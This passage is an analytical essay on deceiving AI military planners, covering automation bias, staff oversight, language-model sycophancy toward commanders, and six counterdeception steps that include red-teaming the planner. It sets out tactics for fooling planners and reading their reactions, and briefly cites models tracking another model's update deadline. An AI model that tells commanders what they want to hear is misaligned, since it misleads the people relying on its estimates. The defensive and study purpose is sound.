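A planner that learns from the enemy's behaviour during a war can pick up a false pattern. A fixed planner avoids this, but any trick that works on it will keep working until someone retrains it. Armies will probably compromise by updating their planners at intervals. A deceiver would then want to know when the last update was, just as Claude and Gemini needed to track GPT-5.2's deadline.

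## How the organisation around the planner changes the result

In June 1944 Rundstedt recognised that Normandy was the main landing, but this changed little because the people who controlled the reserves still expected a second one. An AI planner's estimate likewise matters only if somebody acts on it, so an assessor also has to examine the people and procedures that determine whether it leads to an order.

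### From estimate to order

A command can use a planner to advise its staff, follow the planner's recommendations directly, or do without one. The speeds in this comparison are rough judgements.

| | Staff without AI | Staff advised by AI | Command that follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose belief must change | The commander's, usually through the intelligence staff | The planner's, and the staff must then accept its estimate | The planner's |
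| Who could object | Intelligence officers, subordinate commanders, rival services | The same people, if they still form their own estimates | Anyone with authority to halt the system |
| Time from error to order | Hours to days | Minutes to hours, depending on how much the staff checks | Seconds to minutes |

A quick order doesn't always commit forces immediately. A missile launch is irreversible within minutes, but an armoured corps needs days to reach another coast, and the commander can call it back for part of that time.

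Objections also protect a command better against deceptions meant to make it move forces than against those meant to keep forces in place. In May 1944 a stubborn objector might have stopped the German high command from moving an armoured corps away from Army Group Centre. But the Allies only needed the Fifteenth Army to stay where it was, and it would have stayed there while the staff argued.

If a command needs its staff and its AI planner to agree before it moves, the staff is a useful check only if its mistakes differ from the planner's. Suppose a false army convinces the staff 60 per cent of the time and the planner 40 per cent. If the staff always defers to the planner, the deception works 40 per cent of the time. If both must agree and their mistakes are unrelated, it works 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 per cent of the time. But the staff and the planner read many of the same reports. If every story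 that convinces the planner also convinces the staff, the deception again works 40 per cent of the time.

A staff advised by an AI planner can also reject a correct estimate. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) recounts that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Askew and Salinas suggest flooding an enemy's AI with false signals until the enemy's commanders stop trusting it. A deceiver who managed this would not need to fool the planner, because the staff would ignore its warnings.

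Faster planning gives people less opportunity to object. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in an American corps using the Maven system matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Breaking Defense describes a US Air Force experiment in which AI tools doubled the number of problems people could handle, and officials said decision quality did not fall. But at the same error rate, twice as many decisions contain twice as many errors, and people have less time to catch each one.

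### The War College games

On 18 July 2025, officers on a US Army War College course for theatre army staffs played a wargame set in the Pacific. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a team that could use Donovan, Scale AI's platform, running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of problems in earlier experiments, the organisers had discouraged the team from using it at the start. The team asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed.

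The program's plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. The team noticed the flaw thirty minutes into the game, but one member still deferred to the program, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team was slow to correct the plan and nearly lost.

Wilcox and Metcalf see two faults here. One is anchoring, or staying too close to the first figure or proposal one meets. The other is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own contrary judgement or evidence. They call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", and it concerns only one team. Human staffs also stick to bad first plans when they work without software, as the RAID experiments showed.

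In another exercise, on 1 July, Army strategists in training wrote a policy response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation, so they had not simply anchored on it. But the students did not bring up Taiwan, which was not in the scenario, and the model's output did not mention it either. One exercise with a model that is now old can't support Wilcox and Metcalf's general conclusion that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent. It does show that a staff and its planner can overlook the same possibility, in which case neither can correct the other.

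Other instructors have had better results. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports on a wargame at the Army's Command and General Staff College in November 2025, in which AI raised the output of novice planners and helped them apply doctrine more deeply. The two accounts are compatible, since AI can improve a plan in many ways without correcting the premise behind the plan.

### Whether officers follow bad advice

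Controlled studies suggest that military people follow AI less readily than the War College story implies. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of their wings and tails. The cadets gave an answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change that answer. The study compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

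Cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent, but these seem to be percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent. Both groups also failed to follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but that figure is hard to interpret because it probably includes people whose first answer was already right.

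The cadets responded more to the adviser's reputation than to whether it was a machine. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time after advice from a source described as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when the source was described as still undergoing testing. Kahn and colleagues also cite an earlier review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. Trusting a proven source is reasonable, but Garbo's true reports prepared the Germans to believe his false one. If a deception fools a planner with an excellent peacetime record, it could therefore do more harm than if it fools a less trusted one.

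A much larger study found the opposite of automation bias. Researchers rebuilt a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if many civilians might die, but that more detailed information closed the gap.

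Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on a single study. People may also be more careful in an experiment than in a long war. Press reports claimed that Israeli operators approved some of the real Lavender system's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds, although Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting was probably wrong. The effect of detail is the most useful finding for a deceiver. If detail makes officers trust an AI's recommendation, a carefully staged army with plenty of supporting evidence may deceive both the planner and the people who are supposed to check it.

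Approving a strike differs from judging an enemy's intentions, and a small German experiment comes closer to testing the latter. *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) reports that soldiers had 30 minutes to answer a military leader's questions about the 2017 poison gas attack at Khan Shaykhun in Syria. They worked from 50 news articles, of which about a third were directly useful and another third were unrelated to the attack. Fourteen soldiers had AI search and summaries, and fifteen had only keyword search. Seven experienced analysts, who took nearly four hours on average, set the standard for marking.

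The soldiers with AI scored higher, and their probability estimates were closer to the experts'. But they only matched the others on questions that needed an argument instead of a fact, and deception usually depends on questions of that kind. Nitzl and colleagues also included two trick questions, one of which asked which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed, when none had. The AI search answered both wrongly because it always found some passage that seemed to fit. An AI planner with this fault would find signs of a landing at Calais if asked for them, whether or not the enemy had staged any.

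Time pressure makes people rely more on such answers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far pathology professionals moved their own estimates towards an AI's advice. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it), the average was 0.51, and the effect was stronger when they had less time. Suppose an officer puts the chance of a landing at Calais at 20 per cent and the planner puts it at 90. An officer who doubts the planner and moves only halfway still reaches 55 per cent. That is above the 40 per cent at which guarding Calais became the better choice in the earlier game, so the officer guards Calais, as the deceiver wants.

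The rate of deference differs across these studies. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research finding that people accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time even when the recommendations are wrong, far more often than the cadets did. But Australian Army Research Centre simulations suggest that people may give an AI tool's output no weight. None of these experiments included an enemy who had arranged for the advice to be wrong.

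### Human faults a machine may lack

An AI planner doesn't tire like a night shift, and it has no promotion to lose by disagreeing with its commander. The German officers who kept their posts after Hitler's dismissals in the summer of 1944 had good reason to keep quiet, but a program can report at three in the morning that the commander is wrong and repeat it an hour later. It can also combine files from intelligence services that would never willingly share them.

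The people around the program can reintroduce some of these faults. An officer who has to take an unwelcome estimate to the general may decide to run the analysis again with a different question. A service that distrusts its rival can withhold data, and the planner's output won't show that the rivalry affected it. Software also has limits that resemble fatigue. Wilcox and Metcalf report that the language models in the War College's experiments lacked reliable memory beyond a certain length of text, so a planner could lose track of a doubt that an officer raised a week earlier.

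AI can also make a group agree too easily. Carnegie Endowment (2024) warns that an analyst might hesitate to challenge a system with a reputation for knowing everything. One expert compared using such a system to having Henry Kissinger at the table in a national security meeting. An analyst who already fears for their career if they contradict the general may also fear looking foolish if they contradict the machine.

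### Models that agree with the commander

The German staffs of 1944 also had to contend with a leader who had already made up his mind. An AI planner built on a language model could have a similar problem, because these models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. According to Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, the Chinese army's newspaper has warned that such models may endorse obvious errors to please the user. The legal scholar Jonathan Kwik raises the same concern in *Digital Yes-Men* (2025). A summary by his institute, the Asser Institute, also titled *Digital yes-men*, notes that the Dutch army is developing its own language model, DefGPT, to help its operators in wartime.

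The wording of a prompt can be enough to trigger sycophancy. TechTarget describes a study by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, in which models showed almost no sycophancy when users asked a question. When users stated the same claim as a fact, sycophancy was 24 percentage points higher. So a general who asks which landing is the main one may get a different answer from one who says Normandy is obviously a diversion and asks what to do about Calais.

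A long working relationship with a commander may make an AI planner more sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes flattering the user from adopting the user's worldview. Adopting the user's worldview is more dangerous in a planner, because an estimate can share the commander's assumptions without containing any praise.

Agreeable advice does not always harden people's opinions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make choices in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or updating beliefs. Each participant said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a language model. The model gave 63 per cent more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet people who talked to it ended up less extreme, and the gap between opposite leanings narrowed by 0.22 standard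 deviations. A version instructed to be more sycophantic weakened this effect but did not make people more extreme than those who had no conversation. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had expected the reverse.

The participants also rated the more sycophantic model as less useful, which is some reason to doubt that commanders would demand flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann think the model moderated people's choices because it gave them useful information along with the agreement. That explanation is less reassuring when an enemy is supplying the information. Hitler already expected the landing at Calais, and the Allies filled the German files with evidence for it. A mildly agreeable model that summarised those files honestly would have given him new facts, most of which would have supported his mistake. Sycophancy and deception therefore reinforce each other most when the deceiver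 builds on what the commander already believes.

### One planner for the whole army

Askew and Salinas advise planners to learn how particular enemy commanders interpret information. That knowledge is most useful against an army in which one commander decides for everyone, which suggests that centralised militaries are more exposed to deception. A shared AI planner might make them more so. FPRI (2025), an American think tank, argues that China's army is using AI-driven war planning to make up for its lack of combat experience. If so, fewer officers may have the experience to object to the AI's plans. Lindsay (2023) expects militaries that adopt AI to also adopt more institutionalised procedures to make it work, so other armies may move in the same direction.

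Suppose ten headquarters each have a 30 per cent chance of believing that a false army is real. If they judge separately, three will believe it on average, and the chance that all ten do is about six in a million. If they share one planner and follow it, there is a 30 per cent chance that all ten believe it and a 70 per cent chance that none does. The average is still three, but only the shared planner creates a serious risk of the whole army making the same mistake. Separate staffs would also disagree, which would be a warning.

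A shared system, however, can learn from a single discovery. If one unit captured an inflatable tank, a software update could help every headquarters recognise the type the same day, whereas separate staffs would have to hear about it and believe it. This advantage seems large for mass-produced decoys but is smaller for an invented army group, which an enemy may use only once. The correction also has to be right, and someone with authority has to accept that the planner was wrong, which may be hard in an army that discourages bad news.

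An army can also share software without centralising authority. The US Marine Corps, for example, has opened Maven to all its commands, while American doctrine still delegates decisions to subordinates. China's army may depend less on machines than its reputation suggests. According to War on the Rocks, its newspaper presents AI as an assistant and leaves the final decision to human commanders. Because the newspaper is official, this is better evidence of policy than of practice. An army with both central authority and a single planner is the most exposed to deception, because one false estimate could reach the person who commits the reserves with nobody in between.

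### What the planner's reactions reveal

A deceiver needs to know whether the enemy believes the story. In 1944 the Allies could tell from decrypted signals, but a deceiver without such access has to infer it from what the enemy does, such as moving a reserve or sending a drone to look at a harbour. A consistent planner may make this inference easier. The reasoning is theoretical and again uses Bayes' rule.

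Suppose the deceiver starts with a 50 per cent probability that the enemy believes in a false army. An AI planner moves a certain brigade 90 per cent of the time if it believes the story and 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't. When the brigade moves, the deceiver's probability rises to 90 per cent. A human staff, with its quarrels and delays, might move the brigade 60 per cent of the time if it believed the story and 40 per cent if it didn't. The same move would raise the probability to only 60 per cent, and the deceiver would need about six such independent reactions to reach 90 per cent.

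Fast reactions also let a deceiver run more trials. If staging a sign takes as little effort as a scripted radio call, a deceiver with two weeks could try four or five variations on a staff that takes three days to respond, and dozens on a planner that responds within hours. A stolen or purchased copy of the planner would provide even more feedback without alerting anyone. Feedback is clearest when the command always follows the AI, because a commander who sometimes overrules the planner or waits a day makes its estimate harder to infer from the army's movements.

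Secrecy makes it harder for a deceiver to tell whether a deception has worked. The deceiver cannot see an estimate inside a headquarters until forces move, and a careful army can hide small movements, though satellites make large ones hard to conceal. Software updates also make the deceiver less certain. If there is a 30 per cent chance that an update has made the brigade's movement unrelated to the planner's belief, so that it now moves half the time either way, seeing it move makes the deceiver only 78 per cent sure that the deception worked, instead of 90. But an update takes effect throughout a shared system, so a deceiver who repeats an old trick and sees a new reaction learns that something has changed.

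A defender can remove the feedback by deliberately randomising its decisions. If it guards Calais 60 per cent of the time regardless of the evidence, its choices reveal nothing about what it believes. But it also loses the benefit of its genuine intelligence, and the enemy may still see where the forces ended up. Partial randomness would keep some of that benefit while forcing the deceiver to run more trials, each of which gives the defender another chance to notice that the evidence is staged.

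A defender who recognises the deception can still move the brigade, so that the deceiver commits to an attack the defender is ready for. The deceiver must then judge, as the planner does, whether what it sees is staged.

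## Making a planner harder to deceive

Counterdeception means detecting enemy deception and limiting the harm it does. Limiting harm matters as much as detection, because an army that believes a false story may still recover if it has kept some forces in reserve. The six steps below begin with estimating the chance of deception and end with testing the whole system. Research supports some of them much better than others, and nobody has publicly tested the full sequence on an AI planner.

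### 1. State the chance of deception

The planner should show the probability that the enemy staged the evidence beside every estimate. In the Calais example, leaving out this probability amounted to setting it at zero. *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, a checklist for analysts, advises keeping the deception hypothesis even when no evidence supports it, because a competent enemy hides the signs of deception.

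A planner can base its initial estimate of how likely deception is on what the deception would require of the enemy and what the enemy would gain. Kott and Ownby suggest asking which belief would most benefit the enemy if the planner accepted it. An enemy planning to land in Normandy would most want the Germans to expect a landing at Calais, so signs of a Calais landing deserved the closest checking.

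The figure takes minutes to produce, but it can become impossible to challenge. Heuer (1981) warned in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* that people who assume deception can make almost any evidence fit that assumption. His example is Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet defector whom the CIA confined for more than three years before accepting that he was genuine. The planner should therefore also name in advance an observation that would lower the figure. This step is failing if the figure never falls or rises without changing any recommendation.

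### 2. Trace each report to its origin

Every claim in the estimate should have a record of who first made it, when, and through which channel, so that the planner counts copies of the same story only once. The record also helps to separate ordinary errors from a deception campaign. *Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004), a study for the American research organisation MITRE, distinguishes local deception, such as an agent inventing a report to earn more money, from global deception by an enemy command. A single false report may look the same in both cases, but local errors rarely form a pattern, while a coordinated deception should be consistent across sensors and over time.

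A record of where each claim came from matters most when a source turns out to be false. In an experiment that Heuer describes, people tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and received made-up scores. They kept their impression of their own ability even after the researchers explained that the scores meant nothing. A staff that unmasked the double agent Garbo would have had the same trouble setting aside his reports. A program can delete everything that came from him and rerun the estimate, provided that each claim is still labeled with its source.

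Storing a record of where each claim came from is easy, but intelligence services disguise their sources even from allies, so two services may unknowingly pass on the same agent's reports. An officer can check the records by picking twenty claims and tracing them by hand. If the planner counted several of these claims separately but they share an origin, the records are not good enough.

### 3. Ask how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is false

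Heuer developed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) for intelligence officers. They list every plausible explanation, compare each piece of evidence with all of them, and look for the few items that distinguish one explanation from another. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends the method for controversial questions, partly because it leaves a record of the reasoning.

Stech and Elsässer worry that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) can make analysts easier to deceive. An analyst may check whether the evidence fits a hypothesis but forget to ask how likely that evidence would be if the hypothesis were false. Their example is krypton gas, which they treat as a sign of uranium enrichment. Engineers also use krypton to find leaks in pipelines, and a government might release some to frighten its neighbours. Their version, ACH-CD, adds deception to the list of hypotheses and asks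 how likely the evidence is both if a hypothesis is true and if it is false.

They apply it to the Battle of Midway. In June 1942 the Japanese navy attacked Midway Island, expecting the American carriers to be far away. The Americans had worked out most of the plan from decoded signals, and false radio traffic suggested that their carriers were still in the South Pacific. The carriers were waiting near Midway and sank four Japanese carriers. The table uses evidence that Stech and Elsässer list, with invented probabilities:

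| Evidence | Fits an unsuspecting enemy? | Probability if the carriers are waiting in ambush | Probability if they are not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier radio traffic in the South Pacific | Yes | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| No carriers sighted there after 17 May | Yes | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| Patrols from Midway extended from 500 to 700 miles | Yes | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Stronger defences on Midway | Yes | 0.7 | 0.35 | 2 |

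All four items fit the Japanese plan, so an officer looking only for contradictions would find none. The ratios multiply to 12, which raises Stech and Elsässer's starting probability of an ambush from 9 per cent to 54. However, a garrison that expects an attack will probably extend its patrols and strengthen its defences together. If those two rows count as one, with a ratio of 3, the result is 37 per cent. The radio traffic, which did much to mislead the Japanese, has almost no weight because it would appear with or without an ambush.

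Stech and Elsässer reach 98 per cent using all their evidence, but they chose their probabilities knowing how the battle ended. Their simpler tally also shows little difference between the two methods, with ten items for an ambush and seven against under plain ACH, and nine for and seven against under ACH-CD.

Tests of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on people are discouraging. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had recently trained in ACH with colleagues who had not. Those who used ACH were slightly less accurate, and their probabilities were less consistent with one another. According to Dhami (2019), ACH departs from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others, as they usually do in war. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* suggests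 that analysts may do better with hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns, the reverse of the usual ACH layout.

These results don't settle whether ACH-CD helps against deception. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) point out in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that earlier evaluations assumed perfectly accurate evidence, whereas an enemy tries to corrupt the evidence.

The main drawback is the number of judgements required. Four hypotheses and forty pieces of evidence need 320 probabilities, which would take a staff days to estimate. A language model can fill in the table in seconds, but its figures may be guesses. If two officers, or two runs of the model, produce very different ratios from the same evidence, the result means little.

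### 4. Check what the enemy would find hardest to fake

A planner can also use the ratios to decide where to look next. More radio intercepts from the South Pacific would not have helped the Japanese, because the ratio for those intercepts was close to 1. They would have learned far more by looking at the harbour in Hawaii, where the Americans could hardly have faked carriers.

The Japanese had planned such a flight, Operation K, but cancelled it after finding American ships at the atoll where the aircraft were to refuel. Their fleet was already at sea and kept going. A planner should treat a blocked check as evidence and ask how likely an enemy with nothing to hide would be to block it. Stech and Elsässer suggest that the Japanese could also have provoked a reaction. A feint towards New Guinea or Australia in late May might have revealed that the American carriers had left.

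Besides using fuel and aircraft, checking a target can reveal the positions of the forces involved. A Modern War Institute article includes a fictional story in which an American division in the Pacific finds what looks like a crippled enemy destroyer but is a towed hulk with heaters and recorded radio messages. To confirm and attack the target, the headquarters transmits, aircraft switch on their radars and a submarine sends a signal. The enemy uses these transmissions to locate and strike all three. The article advises deceivers to work out which sensors the enemy will use to verify the deception, then prepare something for each of them.

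A planner that always sends the same drone to check a report helps the deceiver prepare. Varying the checks makes this harder. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) notes that interviewers detect more lies when they ask unexpected questions, and a staff can question an agent the same way.

This step is failing if new reports keep raising the planner's confidence but never change its estimate. Heuer concluded from the psychological research of his time that extra information generally made people more confident but not more accurate.

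### 5. Keep some forces uncommitted

A reserve reduces the harm from a false belief without requiring anyone to discover that it is false. Its value depends on how quickly it can move. In the earlier game, an undefended Calais cost the defender 1.5 and an undefended Normandy cost 1. Suppose the defender can also keep its force inland, where it can reach either coast in time to prevent three-quarters of the loss:

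| Defender's choice | Loss if the landing is at Calais | Loss if it is in Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Guard Calais | 0 | 1 |
| Guard Normandy | 1.5 | 0 |
| Wait inland | 0.375 | 0.25 |

Waiting inland gives the lowest average loss when the probability of Calais is between about 18 and 67 per cent. A planner that puts the probability at 81 per cent would do better on average to guard Calais, but if the enemy had deceived it, it would lose 1 instead of the 0.25 it would lose by waiting inland. A commander who distrusts the 81 per cent might reasonably accept the higher average loss of waiting inland to avoid that larger loss.

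If the reserve arrives in time to prevent only half the loss, holding it back is never better on average than defending the best coast given the estimate. Rommel objected to Rundstedt's central reserve in 1944 because he expected Allied aircraft to stop it from moving.

Waiting also helps an enemy that uses ambiguity-increasing deception to keep the reserve idle. The army should therefore decide beforehand what will trigger the reserve's release, such as a given number of enemy divisions ashore, even if the planner still expects a second landing. This step has failed if the reserve is still waiting after the enemy has landed in strength.

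The army can also vary how it uses the reserve, as the 60–40 rule does, but it will then sometimes send the reserve to the less likely place.

### 6. Stage deceptions against the planner and repeat them

A team that knows how the planner works should try to deceive it, and should mix in genuine scenarios to measure false alarms. The team should also attack the defences. Kott and Ownby warn that when a program looks for patterns in an enemy's behaviour, the enemy could use it to deceive the program's owner.

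Testing also shows whether the planner's suspicion is well calibrated. When a well-calibrated planner gives many scenarios a 60 per cent chance of deception, about 60 per cent of them should involve deception. A war offers too few cases to check this, so the scenarios have to come from tests. *WOLF* (2025) measures calibration in language models playing Werewolf, a party game in which some players secretly lie.

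The army should repeat the tests after every update to the model, because the same instructions can help one model and harm another. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 988 cases with incomplete evidence. The models proposed explanations first directly and then with a library of 12 analytic techniques that included ACH. The techniques raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by nearly 60, on a scale where the best and worst models were about 360 points apart. The cases did not involve deception, but the techniques did harm partly by shortening the list of explanations, and a military planner could drop the deception hypothesis in the same way.

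Testing is probably the most expensive step. Even if a planner raised no false alarms in 300 genuine scenarios, its true false-alarm rate could be about 1 per cent. A team that stops fooling the planner may have run out of ideas, so the army should bring in new people before concluding that the planner is safe.

### What suspicion costs

A planner that suspects deception will sometimes reject the truth. Suppose the enemy has staged 1 report in 20 and the planner catches 97 per cent of the staged ones, the rate that the briefed version of Rouxii achieved on known decoys. Out of 10,000 reports, 500 are staged and 9,500 are genuine:

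| | False alarms on 0.7 per cent of genuine reports | False alarms on 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Staged reports flagged | 485 | 485 |
| Genuine reports flagged | 67 | 950 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 88 per cent | 34 per cent |
| Analysts needed for one eight-hour day, at 15 minutes a warning | 17 | 45 |

The planner catches the same number of deceptions in both columns. At the higher false-alarm rate, two out of three warnings are wrong, and analysts may start ignoring all of them.

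The lower rate may also be optimistic. It comes from Cordeiro and colleagues, whose briefed program raised one false alarm in 142 checks of a genuine login service. That result is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4 per cent, at which only 57 per cent of warnings would be right. Warnings are also less reliable when deception is rarer. If the enemy stages 1 report in 100, only 58 per cent of warnings are right, even at a false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent.

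Human staffs have a poor record with such judgements. Heuer cites ten cases from Whaley's research in which an army obtained the enemy's detailed plans before an attack. The armies believed all five fabricated sets of plans and rejected four of the five genuine ones, so they were right once in ten cases. The sample is tiny, and historians of surprise attacks are likely to miss cases in which the victim judged correctly. In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was probably a cover for an Egyptian attack. Sadat made the visit, and Egypt and Israel later made peace.

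General alertness to deception can make analysts easier to deceive. Heuer argues that analysts who become sceptical of all the evidence fall back on what they already believed and dismiss whatever doesn't fit. An alert German staff in 1944 might have dismissed the evidence for a landing in Normandy.

### Turning suspicion against the planner

A deceiver who knows that the planner looks for tricks can make true evidence look planted. Stech and Elsässer describe two such tactics. In "red flagging", the deceiver displays something real so openly that it looks like bait. In a "double play", the deceiver reveals the truth through a weak or suspicious source, so that the enemy rejects it and trusts the false story more.

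An AI planner with a list of telltale signs may be especially easy to deceive, because the signs lose much of their value once the enemy knows the list. If the planner has learned that a certain seam identifies an inflatable tank, the enemy can paint that seam on real tanks. The planner can guard against this by considering how often the enemy would put the seam on a real tank. ACH-CD applies the same test to all evidence.

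It can be hard to make an enemy suspicious. During the Second World War, the British tried to discredit one of their own double agents so that the Germans would trust the others more, but the Germans kept believing in him however blatantly he acted like a double agent. A planner that holds on to its first judgement would also be hard to mislead by a double play, which relies on making the target suspicious, though it would be easy to mislead in other ways.

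A deceiver can also try to keep the planner from reaching a decision. Even if no single fake succeeds, enough doubtful reports can keep the estimate uncertain and the analysts busy. At 15 minutes per warning, four doubtful reports take up an hour of an analyst's time. The army can limit the delay by setting a deadline and choosing in advance what to do if the planner is still unsure by then, such as holding the reserve inland or using the 60–40 defence.

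### What staffs and AI planners can each do

An AI planner can adopt most of the analytical steps more cheaply than a staff can, but it depends on people for the steps that involve moving forces or sensors:

| Step | Human staff | AI planner | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the chance of deception | Analysts often resist, because doubt weakens all their evidence | Easy to require, harder to make it affect the plan | A deception module in the RAID games, with too few feints to judge |
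| Trace reports | Slow, and people remember discredited reports | Fast if the data keep their origin | Experiments on people, but not on planners |
| Compare hypotheses | Days of work | Seconds, with uneven quality | Poor results for analysts, mixed results for language models, none with deception |
| Check what is hard to fake | Officers can invent new checks and order them | Can rank possible checks, but people usually order them | A reconstruction of Midway |
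| Keep reserves | Familiar to every army | Can calculate when to wait, but a commander must agree | Theory and history |
| Stage deceptions | Each exercise takes officers' time | Thousands of runs, repeated after each update | Wargames, computer networks and Go |

Heuer doubted that one analyst could make the strongest case both for and against deception on a complex question. He proposed a small counterdeception staff to argue that the enemy was being deceptive, but warned against letting it become an elite or a routine devil's advocate. An army could have a second copy of its AI planner make that argument at almost no cost. The copy would probably share the first one's blind spots, so a different model, or an officer who has not seen the first estimate, would be a better choice.

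Any such arrangement also needs a place in routine planning. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *How to Challenge China's Military Deception Tactics* proposes building deception detection into the process that American staffs already use to study the enemy and the terrain before they plan. Staffs would then have to consider deception before they had settled on a plan they wanted to defend.
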